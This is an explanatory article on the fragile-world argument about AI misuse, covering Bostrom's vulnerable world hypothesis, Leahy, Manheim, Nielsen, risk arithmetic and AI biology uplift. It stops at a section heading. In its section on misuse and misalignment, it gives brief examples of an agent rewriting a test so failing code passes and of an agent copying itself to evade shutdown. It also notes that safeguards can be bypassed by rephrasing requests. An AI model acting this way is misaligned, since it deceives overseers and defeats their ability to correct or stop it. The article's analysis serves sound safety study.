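# The fragile-world argument in AI safety and the feasibility of slowing or regulating AI

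## The argument and the terms it uses

The fragile-world argument comes from AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. In this argument, the world is *fragile* in the sense that civilization withstands small shocks but a large one could devastate it, and only a few actors would be needed to cause one. On this view, civilization has survived partly because few people can do enormous damage and very few of those want to. Powerful AI would remove that protection by giving destructive skill to many more people, even if every AI system obeyed its user.

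The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of the idea that covers technology as a whole. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies it to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task. Connor Leahy of the AI alignment company Conjecture argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast that AI well short of superintelligence would already pose the danger. If they are right, building obedient AI does not remove the danger, which raises the policy questions of whether anyone can slow the development of AI and whether governments can regulate it well enough to make a difference.

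### The argument step by step

The argument runs as a chain:

1. Some method of causing civilization-scale harm becomes technically possible.
2. AI makes the method cheaper, so that it takes less money and less expertise.
3. The AI that does this reaches many people and organizations.
4. At least one of them uses it to attack.
5. Defences fail to stop the attack or to contain the damage.

All five steps have to hold, so a critic needs to break only one.

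Nielsen calls a simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable way to cause catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". Whether any such recipe is possible depends on nature rather than on AI, though AI may affect how soon people find out. Nielsen grants that nobody yet knows of one, but he expects superintelligent systems to speed up science so much that they could uncover recipes people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.

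A simple calculation shows how the number of people able to carry out a devastating attack affects the chance that at least one of them tries. Suppose that n people have this ability and that each independently has a chance p of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000, the yearly chance is about 0.1 percent with 100 capable people and about 63 percent with 100,000. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate that an attempt can be likely even when each person is very unlikely to make one, provided n is large enough. As long as n times p is small, the risk grows roughly in proportion to n. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) assumes this proportional relation for engineered pandemics.

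The formula treats p as fixed, which is probably too optimistic. Leahy observes that people who want to hurt others on a large scale are rare and mostly incompetent. If so, lack of skill has kept most of them out of the group able to do such harm. An AI that supplies the skill lets them in, so p rises along with n. However, attempts can fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, attacked the Tokyo subway with poison in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues give the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. The attack is good evidence that groups with apocalyptic aims exist, and it is also evidence that a group with money, followers and scientific training could fall very far short of its aim, at least without AI.

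The last link in the chain is defence. Researchers use the term *offence-defence balance* for the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it, given a particular attacker, defender and goal. The balance can differ between fields. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism, because a pathogen can cross the world before anyone mounts an effective response. For cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. AI helps both sides in each field, and a defender who gets the better tools first may be able to stop an attack.

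### How developers build and release AI models

The AI *models* discussed here are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units, called *weights*, determine what a model produces from a given input. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model that could help an attacker can still do so after better models have replaced it at the frontier.

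Developers produce the weights through *training*, not by hand. Bengio and colleagues divide training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for desirable outputs and penalizes it for others. *Use*, technically called inference, begins after training, when someone gives the model a request and it computes a response.

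Training and using a model both take *compute*, the processing power that these chips supply, but training takes far more than answering a single request. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while a request costs a user little or nothing. Only a few organizations can therefore train a frontier model, but almost anyone can use one, and this difference shapes most of the debate over control. The line between training and use has blurred somewhat, because developers now also improve results by having a model use more compute on each answer to work through intermediate steps before it replies.

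Many current systems are *agents*, which are models that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface so that they can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent is much more useful to an attacker than a chatbot because it can search a piece of software for flaws itself, instead of only explaining how to do so.

The way a developer releases a model determines who can control it later. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they can monitor customers' requests for abuse and cut off accounts. Others publish an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues say open weights have large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources, but note that a developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

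*Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. They have improved, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. They also report that anyone with the model's weights can remove safeguards more easily.

*Alignment* is the broader aim of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers and users can want different things. A model that always did what its user wanted would help a poisoner, even if its developer wanted it to refuse. The fragile-world argument applies even if a company solves this problem for its own models, because the company could not control a model that someone else builds. This is a large part of why Nielsen doubts that alignment is the right goal.

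### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

AI can contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, and people who argue about the fragile world often misunderstand each other because they have different ways in mind.

*Misuse* is harm caused by people who use an AI system for destructive ends. A gang might direct an agent to break into a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records for ransom. The harm occurs because the system does exactly what its user asks.

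*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Reinforcement learning can cause it even when no one intends harm, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent might leave the bug in place and rewrite the test so that the program passes.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An example would be an agent that copies itself to computers its developer cannot locate and keeps acting there after the developer tries to shut it down.

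The programmer can still read the altered test, restore it and switch the agent off, so misalignment alone is not loss of control. Loss of control can also begin without misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as a form of malicious use. The chain set out above is mainly about misuse and does not depend on misalignment, though an AI system that escaped control could take the attacker's place in it.

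### What AI can do in December 2026

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can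 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models in the update complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart exceed the horizons OpenAI and Google found in their own work by factors of 33 and 41. This unevenness matters to the fragile-world argument because attackers can usually check quickly whether a break-in has worked, so progress on checkable tasks probably carries over more readily to computer attacks than to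 slow laboratory work.

In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what human experts had managed. An Anthropic mathematician, working with an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The public cannot use the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees want future frontier models to stay inside the companies, and some want training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it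 safe. Mills's reporting supports this, since unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Holding a model back keeps it from would-be attackers outside the company until someone steals or matches it, but offers much less protection against misalignment.

### Slowing, regulating and the number of actors

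A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, from added safety checks to a complete halt. It gives defenders time to prepare by postponing the day when AI makes a devastating attack cheap. *Regulation* here means binding rules within a country on who may build, release or use AI systems and under what conditions. These rules can limit how many people get hold of a dangerous capability, or make it easier to catch those who abuse it. The two overlap, because a law that requires lengthy testing before release also slows AI development. A slowdown needs rival companies and rival states to hold back together, and it needs *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. A national law doesn't need any foreign government's consent, but people in the country can download a model published abroad within hours.

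According to the argument, the world is fragile because many independent actors could each do great damage, and it takes only one. Having many independent actors also makes a slowdown hard to arrange, because one developer that refuses to take part may be enough to defeat it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research group that releases a powerful biological model because it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, though every other group disagrees. The least cautious group thus decides for everyone. The chance that at least one developer breaks an agreement rises with the number of developers, just as the chance of an attack rises with the number of potential attackers. If each of five developers has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, and they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is about 77 percent. With twenty developers, it falls to about 36 percent.

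Potential attackers and frontier developers are different groups, however, which gives some room for hope. There could be millions of potential attackers, but few developers can train a frontier model, and they will remain few as long as the compute costs so much. Someone who wants to end the world has nothing to gain from a bargain, while a company or government that races ahead usually wants profit or security and would lose both in a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the AI race as a pressure to deploy systems unsafely even though doing so is in no one's best interest. People sometimes escape such situations by agreement. An agreement that leaves out one capable developer may still gain time, and the amount depends on how far behind that developer is.

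## Why some researchers call the world fragile

People who call the world fragile have at least three worries. Nick Bostrom fears that some future invention will make devastation easy or tempting. Connor Leahy thinks that societies have prepared for little beyond ordinary trouble. The risk researcher David Manheim argues that technology grows more fragile as it becomes more complex, even if nobody attacks it. These claims rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

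### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and nobody can put one back, because people cannot un-invent things. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

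To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to explain why to persuade them, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method. No government could have cleared the world of glass, metal and batteries. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, and the authorities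 may execute anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another.

The story is not evidence that such a method exists, but it shows that civilization's future in 1933 depended on a fact of physics that nobody had yet established. If that fact had been different, good policy might not have helped.

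Bostrom generalizes this into the hypothesis that if people go on developing technology, they will "at some point" gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is a world order with three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have widely differing motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even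 if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and Bostrom notes that this share is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is therefore far beyond anything in modern history, though well short of extinction. He set it there so that the harm could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, chiefly intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance.

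The words "at some point" set no deadline, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute but also more plausible than it may first appear. If people have drawn k balls without a black one, and every ball has the same unknown chance of being black, Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the risk of further draws. The rule starts by treating every value of that chance as equally plausible, and gives a probability of (k + 1)/(k + m + 1) that the next m balls are all safe. After 1,000 safe inventions, the next one has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being black, but the chance of getting safely through another 1,000 is about one half. The model is crude, because later inventions may be more powerful than earlier ones and people may learn which directions are dangerous. Bostrom suggests giving the balls textures that offer clues to their colour. Even so, we can infer little about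 an indefinite future from a long run of safe draws.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

Only one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, Type-1, involves large numbers of potential attackers. His example is "easy nukes." In this type, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still make the world vulnerable. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it is a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he expects that somebody would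 probably destroy civilization within a few years.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other's submarines to survive a surprise attack and hit back. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, and each side's fear of being attacked first could have started a war that neither wanted. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create a similar dilemma, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to somebody more reckless.

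In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. No single actor needs to be capable of great harm. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20°C rather than about 3°C, and everyone would still have had the same reasons to burn fuel.

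Type-0 covers accidents in which a technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it because they wrongly believe the benefits exceed the risks. In the example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the yield.

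The fragile-world argument about AI misuse is mostly a claim about Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology makes it easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction. The type of vulnerability matters for policy because a measure that works on one type can do nothing for another. Keeping dangerous tools away from the public would not make two superpowers less afraid of each other. Stopping a lone poisoner would take more than a treaty between those superpowers.

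### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Everyone else is protected because hardly any of them can do much damage. The many-actors formula introduced earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, shows how quickly that protection could disappear. The next example uses larger groups than before, with the same invented p of one in 100,000 per year.

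| Actors able to attack | Expected successful attacks per year | Chance of at least one per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000, with defenders stopping 99% of attempts | 0.1 | about 10% |

Even if defenders stop 99 of every 100 attempts, about ten attempts a year would give attackers about a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year and about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once within ten years.

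Whether successful attacks would devastate civilization also depends on how many people each one kills. If each kills a million people, ten attacks a year would take 120 years to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, although the world economy might collapse much sooner. If a single attack can kill a billion people, the risk of devastation depends almost entirely on the chance of at least one successful attack. This is why most concern about Type-1 weapons centres on engineered pathogens, which can spread on their own.

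The formula also holds only if the actors decide independently, and often they do not. Suppose the million belong to 1,000 organizations with 1,000 members each, and all the members follow their leader. There are then only 1,000 independent decisions, and the yearly chance of an attack drops from near certainty to about 1 percent. Doubt about whether the weapon works also lowers the estimate. If there is a 50 percent chance that the method does not work at all, the chance of a successful attack cannot exceed 50 percent, however many people try it.

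Defences can also fail together. A 99 percent success rate could mean that defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, or that they stop every attempt in 99 years out of 100 and none in the remaining year. In the second case, the yearly chance of a successful attack is only about 1 percent, but about ten attacks succeed in the bad year. Imitation raises the number of attacks that follow the first one, but it doesn't change the chance of the first, because copycats need an earlier attack to copy.

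The assumption that p stays constant is equally doubtful. People differ in how likely they are to attack. Within a single year this barely changes the result, because when every p is small the risk depends almost entirely on the sum of these probabilities. Over many years it can matter a great deal. If attackers are people with a settled wish to destroy, rather than ordinary people who each have a slight chance of snapping, a group of 1,000 that contains no such person remains safe year after year. The first people able to attack may also be unusual. Bostrom expects some dangerous techniques to require specialist training and equipment at first, so laboratories could screen the few people who had them. And p probably falls as weapons become more destructive. Bostrom thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would take part in malicious hacking.

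Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would want to attack, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive a black-ball technology would be or how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If that number could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, then halving the supply of attackers helps only when there were enough before the cut and too few after it. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance of this is about 0.3 out of 4, or 7.5 percent.

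These corrections mostly weaken the claim that an attack is certain. Risk still increases as more people gain the ability to attack, unless p falls at least as fast as n rises. The size of the risk depends on p, which nobody has measured for weapons of this kind.

### Leahy and the Tylenol poisonings

Leahy is more concerned with the state of society than with any particular weapon. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023), he described the world as very resistant to small and medium shocks but not at all resistant to big ones. He argued that people protect themselves against daily and yearly trouble and accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange. Similarly, a levee keeps a town dry in ordinary years, so people build on the low ground behind it, and the rare flood that overtops it does more damage than the yearly floods did.

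Leahy called the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 medium shocks, the Second World War a big one and the Black Death bigger still. He took it as a bad sign that governments cut their spending on pandemics soon after the warning of COVID-19.

If he is also right that malicious people are few and mostly incompetent, a target may be safe only because nobody dangerous has thought of attacking it. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute podcast about a senior official who pointed to a large window in a government office and asked what would stop a teenager from flying a drone full of explosives through it. Nothing would have stopped it at the time, but the government has since installed defences, according to Leahy, who named neither the official nor the country.

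Leahy's better-documented example is the Tylenol poisonings, which he recounted from memory, warning that he might get details wrong. In 1982 somebody put potassium cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, in the Chicago area, and seven people died. In Leahy's account, pill bottles had no seals then, nobody ever took credit for the attack, and dozens of people copied it once one person had come up with the idea.

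The record supports Leahy's main point but corrects some of the details. Some forms of tamper-resistant packaging did exist in 1982, but HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) explains that no federal standard made their use uniform. A man named James Lewis did claim responsibility, and Time reported that he wrote to the manufacturer demanding $1 million to "stop the killings". A court convicted him of extortion, but no evidence ever tied him to the poisonings, according to Wikipedia's *Chicago Tylenol murders*. Leahy's "dozens" of imitations may be too low. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted more than 270 incidents of product tampering in the month after the poisonings, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*. WTKR's *How an unsolved murder mystery changed our pill bottles* (2018) also lists later deaths. A woman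 killed her husband and a stranger with poisoned Excedrin in 1986, and a man who tried to kill his wife with poisoned Sudafed in 1991 killed two strangers instead.

The episode is good evidence that an easy attack can go unused because people haven't thought of it. Anybody could have poisoned a bottle on a shop shelf before 1982, but the wave of tampering began only after the news from Chicago. It also shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly. The episode matters for Leahy's view of AI because a system that suggests ideas could supply the missing idea without giving anyone new equipment or skill.

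The 1982 Tylenol poisonings are much weaker evidence that the world is fragile. The House of Representatives held a hearing within two weeks, the FDA introduced packaging rules, and manufacturers adopted seals that show when a container has been opened. The FDA concedes that packaging "cannot be 100 percent tamper-proof", and copycat attacks continued to kill people, but only a few at a time. Society repaired the weakness after a small shock, as Leahy's account predicts, so the case doesn't show whether he is right about large ones.

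Leahy's own account of history complicates his argument about large shocks. He says that humanity "got through just fine" after disasters bigger than any since the Second World War. If medieval Europe could survive the Black Death, anyone who thinks the modern world is more fragile needs to explain what has changed. Leahy does not explain this in any detail, but Manheim does.

### Manheim and fragility without an attacker

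Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This could happen without a "black ball", a single technology that destroys civilization by default, because beneficial and mixed technologies (white and grey balls) can together make systems fragile enough to collapse. Leahy also describes the world as fragile, but Manheim's version doesn't involve a malicious actor.

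He begins with a simple model of a system that stops working if any one of its components fails. If the components fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…, with one factor for each component. A system of 100 components, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, has about a 63 percent chance of failing that year. This is the same calculation as the one for many actors, with components instead of people.

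Farming is his main illustration. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips and an internet connection to remote servers that calculate how much to water. If the servers fail, every farm that uses them loses them at the same time, so neighbours cannot help each other.

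Manheim is open about how much has to be true. His case for rising fragility rests on three assumptions, and he says that the failure of any one would refute the hypothesis:

- At least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, continues to gain efficiency at the expense of resilience.
- Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that backups become easy to afford.
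- Weak points remain hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise.

He adds that fragility ends in collapse only if people cannot go back to simpler systems. Failures must also be rare enough that people build far beyond the point where they could still go back. And failures must either spread from one system to another or strike many systems at once because all of them depend on the same thing.

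Manheim has evidence for several of these sources of fragility. Farms discard old equipment, and they lose old skills when workers leave. Car companies had tried to reduce their risk by using several paint suppliers, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut a pigment factory, they discovered that all of those suppliers bought metallic pigment from it. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that between 12 and 13 percent of a firm's direct suppliers relied on the same supplier themselves. An outage at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to track customers, briefly halted sales work across several industries.

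He expects firms to spend too little on resilience, for economic reasons. A company can lose no more than its own value, but its failure may harm everyone who depended on it, so it has no financial reason to insure against all the damage. Moderate spending can even make things worse in the long run. It makes failures rarer, which encourages people to build larger and more tightly connected systems, and these cause more damage when they do fail.

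The simple model exaggerates the danger when there are backups. If each of the 100 components has a backup that also has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the original, the system's yearly chance of failure drops from 63 percent to about 1 percent. This reduction depends on the backups being independent, and Manheim argues that in technology they often are not, since a second copy of a program contains the same bug as the first. Backups in ecosystems are more independent because different species can fill the same role.

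Computer networks are the most obvious counterexample because they are highly complex but not especially fragile. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to be resilient, and only against the faults they expected. That is a fair description, but it implies that people can build robust complex systems when they choose to. This makes fragility look like a tendency that competition encourages rather than something inevitable.

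His examples are also a long way from collapse. Car companies ran short of some colours, and Salesforce came back online. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, review research on how disruptions spread through the global system. They agree that disruptions can cascade, and one framework they describe traces modern crises to the growing scale of human activity, tighter connections and declining diversity. Researchers have applied the same framework to the collapse of Late Bronze Age societies. But Arnscheidt and colleagues note that such work typically deals with events smaller than a global catastrophe, which they define roughly as the death of 10 percent or more of humanity. They also point out that complex systems have feedbacks that damp disturbances as well as feedbacks that amplify them. The evidence that cascades occur is strong,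 but nothing yet shows that one big enough to end civilization becomes almost certain as technology advances.

If Manheim is even partly right, his argument fills a gap in Leahy's account. A society that relies on a few shared services gives an attacker a few very valuable targets, and damage that would have stayed local in a medieval economy might now spread. Bostrom's remedies of better policing and fewer malicious people would do nothing about a factory that everyone unknowingly depends on. Manheim instead calls for more investment in technologies that make systems resilient.

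### The Friendly World alternative

Many people instead assume that science will not discover anything civilization cannot handle. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls this position the Friendly World Hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He sees this hypothesis and Bostrom's as ends of a continuum, and someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of finding a black ball rejects both.

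He held the friendly view for most of his life, and thinks it made sense while even medium-scale destruction was very hard. He argues that people now divide over whether recipes for ruin are possible. He first thought the answer depended only on the laws of physics and the level of technology, but later decided that it also depends on the state of the world. For instance, whether a particular molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. Defenders therefore have some hope of stopping a recipe from working by changing the surroundings.

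A natural argument for a friendly world is that if easy catastrophes were possible, they would already have happened. Physicists have applied this argument to Ice-9, the fictional form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. The Earth has had a vast amount of water for billions of years, so if Ice-9 could form easily, it would have done so by now, and people would not exist.

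Nielsen accepts the reasoning for things that nature explores by chance, but water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have tried only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understands water uses theory to decide where to look instead of searching at random, and people have usually found new weapons this way. No nuclear bomb occurred on Earth by accident before physicists worked out how to build one.

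Nielsen illustrates the reply with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, one of them could set the planet's surface alight by making a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the details, but the example shows how a world could seem safe until somebody learned enough to destroy it.

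Bostrom similarly reasons that the Earth's climate cannot be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, because past levels were about ten times today's and complex life evolved anyway. This reasoning does not extend to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer and also trap heat. Nature produces hardly any of them, so the planet's long survival is no evidence that they are harmless. The argument that disaster would already have struck is therefore much weaker for things that only a laboratory can make than for things that have occurred in nature.

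The reply about directed search removes a reason for confidence but gives no evidence that a recipe exists. It does explain why AI worries Nielsen so much, since AI could make the search much faster. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen writes that the discovery of such recipes is his greatest concern about superintelligence and that he finds it very likely. He also admits that people's intuitions on the matter depend heavily on their training and that a few examples rarely change them. No experiment could safely settle the dispute. If somebody found a cheap way to end civilization and used it, that would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis but would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable.

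By 2026 Nielsen had come to think it was better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources, and by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. Institutions can make the world less vulnerable. This version is easier to use than Bostrom's, because a government can try to reduce vulnerability without first deciding whether a black ball exists.

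### The record of recovery

Defenders of a friendly world can point to a good record of averting predicted disasters. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalls growing up with predictions of disaster from overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Better food production, birth control and urbanization largely defused the fear of overpopulation, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, largely dealt with the ozone hole. He warns that pessimists often assume a problem has no solution because they don't know of one.

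The ozone treaty, however, solved a problem of Bostrom's Type-2b, in which damage builds up slowly as many people act on ordinary motives. Governments had time to negotiate, and the treaty could succeed even if a few producers cheated. With a Type-1 weapon, governments would not have that time, and a ban could fail if even a few people cheated. Most successful recoveries have been from problems that people could detect in advance.

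Wars and pandemics are a closer comparison, and the world has recovered from all of them. That record is partly misleading, because an extinct species would have nobody left to write about it. But a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of one in modern times is evidence that such events have been uncommon under modern conditions. The world can also recover when particular societies do not. Bostrom notes that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, European inventions such as ocean-going ships amounted to a black ball that somebody else had drawn.

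Nuclear weapons are the hardest part of the record to interpret. No country has used one in war since 1945. Nielsen credits this partly to individuals, and says that at least twice one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through the Cold War without nuclear war, but he also cites prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. One history without a nuclear war is consistent with both views. It is also poor evidence about a world in which a million people could do comparable damage, because only a handful of states have ever had nuclear weapons, and all of them had cities of their own to lose.

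## What AI adds to biological and cyber attacks

The danger AI adds depends partly on how much a lack of skill has held attackers back. It held back Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the cult's biological weapons programme failed, although its chemical programme partly succeeded. Members tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease in the Tokyo area, but investigators never confirmed an infection.

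Aum's scientists could read the published research. Much of what they lacked was *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how people pick up by watching someone competent or by failing repeatedly. A model that could recite every textbook would have been of limited use to them unless it could also pass on some of this know-how.

People who argue about AI and weapons often confuse three measures. *Capability* is what a model can do in a test. *Uplift* is how much better a particular person does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. *Recorded harm* is the damage attackers have done with AI's help. A very capable model may give little uplift if the user is a beginner who cannot follow its answers or an expert who does not need them. Large uplift may also lead to no harm if the people who get it don't want to hurt anyone.

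### Biology on paper and on screen

Models overtook human experts on written biology tests in 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialized questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives the best model's accuracy as 43.8 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own areas. An organizer of a laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on similar troubleshooting questions.

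More recently, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job scientists usually give to specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. UA.News, summarizing a report in Nature, put the share of designs that bound at about 11 percent. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests were needed to find out which designs worked. The result is mainly good news for drug research, since many medicines work by binding to a target in the body. It matters for biological risk because the models contributed to something new instead of repeating published work.

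These results measure the models' capability, but measuring uplift requires observing people as they use the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models outperformed those with only the internet, and on some tasks they also outperformed experts. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were on average 4.16 times more accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

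### A trial with 153 novices

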